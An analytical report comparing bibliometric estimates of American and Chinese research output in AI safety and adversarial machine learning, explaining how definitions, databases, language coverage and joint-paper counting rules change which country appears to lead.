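China's lead in adversarial AI is probably smaller than in several other AI fields. ASPI gives a technology a "high" monopoly risk if the leading country has at least three times the research of the next one and at least eight of the ten top institutions. In the 2026 update, four AI technologies led by China have this rating. Machine learning and advanced data analytics are new to the group, and the other two must be computer vision and generative AI, which already had the rating in The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). Adversarial AI isn't one of the four,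 so China must miss at least one of the two thresholds there.

ETO has more recent figures for a similar topic. Its Almanac page *Adversarial machine learning* counts 8,984 articles from China and 6,064 from the United States between 2019 and 2024. The table compares these figures with ASPI's and with ETO's for safety research as a whole.

| Count | Years | China | US | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
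| ASPI, adversarial AI, highly cited | 2018–2022 | 30.9% | 25.1% | 0.8 |
| ASPI, machine learning, highly cited | 2018–2022 | 33.2% | 17.9% | 0.5 |
| ETO, adversarial machine learning, top-cited | 2019–2024 | 32% | 26% | 0.8 |
| ETO, adversarial machine learning, all | 2019–2024 | 27% | 18% | 0.7 |
| ETO, AI safety, top-cited | 2019–2024 | 16% | 30% | 1.8 |
| ETO, AI safety, all | 2019–2024 | 12% | 21% | 1.75 |

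China's annual output of articles on adversarial machine learning grew by 105% between 2019 and 2024, while American output fell by 9%. If both changed at a steady rate, each country published about 1,000 articles in 2019, and in 2024 China published about 2,080 and the United States about 960.

Nine of the ten institutions with the most articles on adversarial machine learning are Chinese, and the tenth is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. This list is very different from ETO's safety ranking, where Carnegie Mellon comes first.

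ETO's adversarial machine learning topic evidently extends well beyond safety, so these figures don't show that China leads a branch of AI safety. For the same years, ETO counts 8,984 Chinese articles on adversarial machine learning but only 6,772 on safety. At least 2,212 of the adversarial machine learning articles, about a quarter, are therefore not in the safety count. The safety classifier's ordinary misses could account for a gap of that size, but the actual gap must be larger. It would be a quarter only if every Chinese safety article were about adversarial machine learning, which can't be the case.

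ETO's topic is also much larger than ASPI's, since its percentages imply about 33,000 articles in six years, four times as many as ASPI found in 21 years. Some of this difference comes from preprints and other material that Web of Science doesn't cover. Some may come from articles on generative adversarial networks, a method that trains two models against each other to produce realistic images or data. The method shares the word "adversarial" but needn't involve an attack. The State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, is among the ten companies with the most articles, which would be less surprising if the topic included such networks.

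Differences in scope probably also explain part of the contrast with the CSET study. Toner and Acharya found that the US was clearly ahead in robustness papers between 2018 and 2020, whereas ETO's figures suggest that the two countries were about level in adversarial machine learning in 2019. Later changes in research can't explain why the studies already differ for 2019. China has probably gained on the US in robustness since then, but comparing the two studies would exaggerate the gain.

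### Carnegie's use of papers as evidence

Sheehan (2024), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, cites "a growing number of research papers" as evidence that Chinese scientists and officials had become more concerned about extreme risks from AI. He doesn't say how many papers there were or cite a study that counted them.

His argument depends more on who wrote the papers than on how many there were. One example is a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, whose co-author Wen Gao runs a major Chinese laboratory and has briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI. Another is a 2023 paper on extreme risks by Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Lan Xue, who chairs a government advisory body, with the Western researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In a bibliometric count, each would add at most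 one paper to China's total. These papers are better evidence of what influential people think than of the volume of research, so the article doesn't provide independent support for a Chinese growth rate.

Sheehan writes that China's leading AI companies had published relatively little work on the safety of frontier systems, unlike their American counterparts. ETO's broader safety figures fit this claim, with 3.7 times as many articles from the American companies in its top ten as from the Chinese ones. The gap is much smaller in adversarial machine learning, where the five American companies in ETO's top ten have 451 articles and the five Chinese companies have 385. Chinese companies do publish on attacks and defences, so the gap in safety research as a whole must come mostly from other topics.

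### What a single share hides

China's 12% share of safety articles is an average over areas in which its position differs. If area *i* makes up a fraction *w* of the world's safety articles and China has a share *s* of that area, its overall share is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

ETO doesn't publish these numbers for its safety set, but a hypothetical case shows how much the areas could differ. Suppose that a quarter of the 56,000 safety articles, or 14,000, are about adversarial machine learning, and that China has 27% of them and the United States 18%, the same shares as in ETO's wider topic.

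| | China | US | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning (14,000 articles) | 3,780 (27%) | 2,520 (18%) | 0.7 |
| All other safety research (42,000 articles) | 2,992 (7%) | 9,309 (22%) | 3.1 |
| Total | 6,772 (12%) | 11,829 (21%) | 1.75 |

In this case, the overall ratio of 1.75 would describe both parts poorly. Anyone relying on it would greatly overestimate China's output on alignment and interpretability, and would be wrong about which country leads in research on attacks on AI models.

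A change in the mix of topics can also change China's overall share of safety research, even if its share of each topic stays the same. For example, if adversarial work grew from 25% to 40% of safety research, China's overall share would rise from 12% to 15%. Growth in interpretability research would lower it again. China's overall share could also stay the same while its share of one area rose, if the world's research shifted towards areas where China publishes less.

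The direction of these differences is better supported than their size. Concordia AI's rule on model size excluded many papers, but its finding that Chinese interpretability work was scarce in early 2024 agrees with the CSET study. ASPI's and ETO's data both show a strong Chinese presence in adversarial research, even though they rely on different databases and counting rules.

A researcher could get better numbers by sorting the safety articles in ETO's free overlay by area, using keywords like Toner and Acharya's. The researcher would also need to read a sample from each area, because authors often mention interpretability in an abstract without studying it. This recount would compare the areas under one definition of safety and one counting rule.

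## Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree mainly because the studies count different kinds of papers. The topics a study covers can change which country comes first, but how it counts joint papers usually matters much less. Data errors probably explain much of the remaining disagreement.

The table gives one headline figure from each study except Toner and Acharya's study of three safety areas, which it omits because that study's data end in 2020.

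| Exercise | Years | Definition | Corpus | Counting rule | Headline figure | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2019–2024 | Broad AI safety research | Merged Academic Corpus, English title or abstract | Whole counting | US 21%, China 12% | 1.75 |
| Concordia AI | November 2023 to May 2024 | Frontier AI safety research | Hand-picked papers and preprints | One paper for each substantial Chinese contribution | Nearly 15 Chinese papers a month | None (China only) |
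| Stanford HAI | 2025 | Responsible AI research | Six AI conferences | Whole counting | China 812 papers, US 394 | 0.5 |
| ASPI | 2018–2022 | Adversarial AI, highly cited papers | Web of Science | Fractional counting | China 30.9%, US 25.1% | 0.8 |

### Ten papers under four sets of rules

Different counting rules can produce different results from the same papers. In an invented set of ten, four papers have only Chinese authors, four have only American authors, and two have both. The frontier column assumes that curators apply Concordia AI's rules to American papers as well. The last column divides the credit for each paper among its authors.

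| Paper | Authors | Broad English database | Frontier list | Conference keywords | Highly cited, divided credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robustness of a small image model (computer vision conference) | Chinese | China | – | – | – |
| 2. Adversarial attack on a large language model (NeurIPS, highly cited) | 3 Chinese, 1 American | Both | China | Both | China 0.75, US 0.25 |
| 3. Unlearning in a large language model (preprint) | Chinese | China | China | – | – |
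| 4. Safety tests for a large language model (journal, Chinese text only) | Chinese | – | China | – | – |
| 5. Differential privacy in a small model (ICLR) | Chinese | – | – | China | – |
| 6. Fairness of a loan-scoring model (FAccT) | American | US | – | US | – |
| 7. Interpretability of a small network (ICML, highly cited) | American | US | – | US | US 1 |
| 8. Alignment of a large language model (NeurIPS, highly cited) | American | US | US | – | US 1 |
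| 9. Discrimination by hiring software (AIES) | American | US | – | US | – |
| 10. Tests for dangerous abilities in a large language model (preprint) | 2 American, 1 Chinese | Both | US | – | – |
| **Papers in the count** | | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **China's share** | | 50% | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| **US share** | | 75% | 40% | 80% | 75% |
| **US-to-China ratio** | | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Estimates of China's share range from 25% to 60%, although nobody made a mistake in counting. The broad database omits paper 4 because the paper has no English text, and paper 5 because it is about privacy. The conference search includes paper 5 but misses paper 8 because its abstract mentions alignment but uses none of the listed keywords.

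The frontier list is so small that one judgement could raise China's share from 60% to 80%. Paper 10 would count for China too if the curators decided that its Chinese author had made a substantial contribution. Switching the broad database to fractional counting has a smaller effect. China's share falls from 50% to 39%, but the American share falls too, so the US-to-China ratio rises only from 1.5 to 1.6.

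### How far each choice changes the ratio

ETO's ratio of 1.75 is a convenient starting point for real data because ETO publishes enough detail to vary several choices. Each row below shows the 2019–2024 count with one change.

| Change | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 1.75 |
| Count adversarial machine learning instead of safety | 0.7 |
| Count responsible AI papers at six conferences instead | 2.8 |
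| Add a rough allowance for missing Chinese-language articles | 1.5 |
| Split joint US–Chinese articles equally | 1.8 to 2.0 |
| Keep only top-cited articles | 1.8 |
| Estimate 2024 alone, assuming steady growth | 1.2 |
| Remove false positives, assuming they are spread evenly over AI papers | 3.3 |

The adversarial machine learning row best isolates the effect of changing the definition, because the corpus, years and counting rule stay the same. The conference row changes both the definition and the corpus. The false-positive row is an extreme case, but it shows that unmeasured classifier error could matter as much as a deliberate choice.

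### Definition

ETO counted 6,772 Chinese safety articles for 2019–2024, an average of about 94 a month. Concordia AI found nearly 15 a month in late 2023 and early 2024, about a sixth as many.

That comparison understates the difference, because ETO's average includes years when Chinese output was much lower. If Chinese output grew at a steady rate, ETO's count would have reached about 155 papers a month by early 2024, and Concordia AI's list would be about a tenth of that. The two figures are compatible, because a narrow definition and a strict selection rule should produce a much smaller number.

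The definition also affects the growth rate. On the same assumption, ETO's monthly count rose by about a fifth between mid-2023 and early 2024, while Concordia AI's rose two and a half times. Frontier research was a small, young part of the field, so it could grow much faster than the whole. Applying Concordia AI's growth rate to all Chinese safety research would exaggerate the increase.

Concordia AI's list isn't a subset of ETO's. For example, *The State of AI Safety in China* features a study involving the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, on using large language models to detect deepfakes. ETO normally leaves out work that uses AI as a tool against an outside threat, so it might well exclude this study. Dividing Concordia AI's count by ETO's therefore gives only a rough idea of the share of Chinese safety research that concerns frontier models.

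### Conferences and databases

Stanford HAI's AI Index figures, including its revised counts for 2024, give 3,277 American and 1,154 Chinese responsible AI papers for 2019–2024, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. ETO's ratio for the same years is 1.75 to 1.

The shares differ even more. American authors contributed to 74% of the conference papers and Chinese authors to 26%, while their shares in ETO's database are 21% and 12%. Both shares are higher at the conferences partly because ETO covers research from many more places and has many articles with no recorded country.

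The choice of conferences and keywords seems at least as likely as stronger papers to explain why the United States does better at selective conferences, since two of the six conferences specialise in fairness and ethics. ETO's citation data offer little evidence that American papers are stronger on average, because the American lead is hardly any wider among top-cited articles than among articles overall. However, citations and conference acceptance are different tests of quality.

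### Language

The *ETO Research Almanac*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's guide to its dashboard, warns against using the dashboard to draw definitive conclusions about China's total research output, because a full count would also need Chinese-language articles. According to the guide, Chinese is the second most common language in academic publishing, after English.

A correction for language has to cover both the articles that ETO's English rule excludes and those in Chinese journals that ETO can no longer access.

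ETO counted 11,829 safety articles from the United States and 6,772 from China. About 5,060 more Chinese articles would make the totals equal, so ETO would have to have missed about three Chinese articles for every four it counted.

A count from a Chinese database such as CNKI would show whether this is plausible, but none of the studies in the table includes one. The count would have to use ETO's definition, because a simple search for 人工智能安全 would return many articles that ETO would exclude. If the search returned 10,000 articles, about half would have to meet ETO's definition and be missing from its count for the two countries' totals to be equal.

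The indirect evidence suggests a smaller number. In Schoeberl and colleagues' tests, a keyword search that included Chinese terms put China's share of AI papers at 44%, while ETO's type of classifier put it at 38%. If language explained the whole difference and safety research followed the same pattern, China's count of safety articles would rise by 16%, or about 1,100.

That estimate is crude because the two searches differed in more than language. Toner and Acharya's informal check with translated keywords suggests the true number could be even smaller.

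The same correction has a much larger effect on the order of the two countries in recent years:

| Additional Chinese articles, as a percentage of ETO's count | Additional articles, 2019–2024 | Ratio, 2019–2024 | Ratio, 2024 alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| 16% | about 1,100 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | about 3,400 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 75% | about 5,060 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

ETO's data show a clear American lead over the six-year period, which only a very large missing literature could erase. About 400 missing articles would erase the lead for 2024 alone, so the data can't establish which country published more safety research that year.

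False positives have the opposite effect. If they were spread evenly across AI research, China would need about 6,800 more articles over the six years to catch up.

### Joint papers

Whole counting adds each joint US–Chinese paper to both countries' totals, which brings the ratio of those totals closer to 1 than if joint papers were excluded.

Let *U* be the American count, *C* the Chinese count and *J* the number of joint papers. The whole-count ratio is *U*/*C*. Splitting each joint paper equally gives

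(*U* − *J*/2) / (*C* − *J*/2),

and leaving joint papers out gives (*U* − *J*) / (*C* − *J*).

ETO doesn't give the number of joint safety papers (*J*), but it can be roughly estimated from CSET's data on highly cited AI papers from 2021. Joint papers made up about 17% of the Chinese papers and 28% of the American ones. If the same percentages held for safety research, there would be about 1,150 joint articles based on China's count, or about 3,300 based on the US count.

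| Joint articles | Whole counting | Equal split | Joint articles left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,150 | 1.75 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| about 3,300 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Splitting credit for joint papers equally between the two countries raises the ratio by at most 14% in this range. Fractional counting gives a different result if one country usually supplies more of the authors. With ETO's totals, it raises the ratio if Americans make up more than about 36% of the American and Chinese authors on joint papers. If a typical joint paper had three Chinese authors and one American, fractional counting would lower the ratio slightly.

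Adding the two countries' shares also overstates their combined share, because it counts joint articles twice. The sum of 21% and 12% is 33% of the world's safety articles, but counting each joint article once gives between 27% and 31%.

Differences in how studies credit joint papers can't explain Stanford HAI's result for 2025. Even if all 394 American papers had Chinese co-authors and the United States received full credit for every one, China would still have 418 papers of its own. Only a different set of papers or a correction to the affiliation data could put the United States ahead.

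### Published tests and a possible recount

The closest published tests concern AI research in general rather than safety. Schoeberl and colleagues tried four search methods and found a US-to-China ratio of between about 0.3 and 0.4 with each. China led under every method, though the size of its lead varied.

CSET's recount of ASPI's machine learning comparison reversed the order, but it changed several things at once, so it can't show which change caused the reversal.

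Outsiders could run a similar test on safety papers with ETO's free file of classifications. As the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex* explains, the file labels papers on large language models and cybersecurity as well as AI safety. This makes several definitions easy to compare:

- All papers with the AI safety label would reproduce ETO's broad definition.
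- Papers with both the AI safety and large language model labels would approximate frontier research.
- Leaving out papers that also have the cybersecurity label would show how much of each country's count lies between safety and security.

Counting the papers labelled both "safety" and "large language models" would give the American figure that Concordia AI's work lacks. The count would include papers on some models too small for Concordia AI to consider and omit papers on specialised models for biology or chemistry. A researcher could check how closely the two methods match by looking up Concordia AI's papers in the file and counting how many have both labels.

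ETO updates the file monthly, so a recount could also cover 2025 and 2026.

### Different questions and real disagreements

ETO ranks the United States first in safety research, while ASPI ranks China first in adversarial AI. Both rankings can be correct because they cover different topics.

News reports can make such results look contradictory by shortening the description of what each study counted. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence* reports that China overtook the United States in responsible AI papers "at major AI conferences in 2025". This accurately summarizes the AI Index. If the report had left out the words "responsible" and "conferences", it would seem to contradict ETO's finding that the United States leads, even though the two counts cover different years and different papers.

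The 2024 estimates are harder to reconcile. The AI Index gives a ratio of 2.4, twice the 1.2 that ETO's data imply. The choice of conferences could explain the difference, but so could incomplete 2024 data or uneven growth in ETO's yearly counts.

Different definitions also can't explain the odd changes within each series, such as the fall in ETO's American total between editions. These changes must come from errors or revisions in the data.

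The biggest open question is whether American output halved in 2025, as the AI Index reports. An ETO edition for 2020–2025 could help check this. The six-year total would rise from 11,829 to about 13,100 if American safety output had kept growing at its average rate, but would fall to about 11,600 if it had halved. The test would work only if ETO left its older data unchanged and had nearly complete records for 2025.

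### Which findings hold across methods

Every count that tracks Chinese safety output over time shows it growing. ETO's annual count rose by 365% between 2019 and 2024. In the AI Index, China averaged 166 papers a year in 2019–2023 and had 322 in 2024. The Index's 2025 figure is doubtful.

Concordia AI's count has also continued to rise, reaching 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That implies growth of about 74% a year, but two single months are a weak basis for a rate. If papers appeared independently, random variation alone would give a 95% range for the true increase over those ten months from a factor of about 1.0 (no growth) to 2.4. The longer series is stronger evidence of growth, since the count was only 6 a month in mid-2023.

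China has also gained on the United States in both series that track the two countries over time. ETO's US-to-China ratio fell within its current edition, and the AI Index's fell from 3.0 in 2019–2023 to 2.4 in 2024. The AI Index's decline continues in 2025 even if Stanford HAI accidentally swapped the two countries' figures for that year, because the corrected ratio would be 2.1.

The United States still leads in the multi-year totals for safety as a whole. Stanford HAI notes that the country has the most responsible AI papers for 2019–2025, despite the 2025 reversal. The ratio over those seven years is 1.9, close to ETO's 1.75 for 2019–2024.

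American researchers also devote a larger share of their AI work to safety, at least in the counts that can be compared with a matching total of AI papers. This is true even in adversarial machine learning, where China publishes more papers. The topic accounts for 2.3% of American AI articles in ETO's database and 2.0% of Chinese ones. ASPI's highly cited papers show the same pattern.

The studies do not consistently show a rising Chinese share of the world's safety papers. ETO puts China's share at 12% in all three editions, probably because articles with no recorded country hide an increase. In the AI Index, China's share was 26% in 2019–2023 and 25% in 2024, then jumped to 53% in 2025. The share barely changed in 2024 because Chinese output and the total at the six conferences both doubled from their 2019–2023 averages.

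The leading country also changes with the method. The United States leads in ETO's broad count, and China leads in both counts of adversarial research. In the AI Index, the leader depends on the year.
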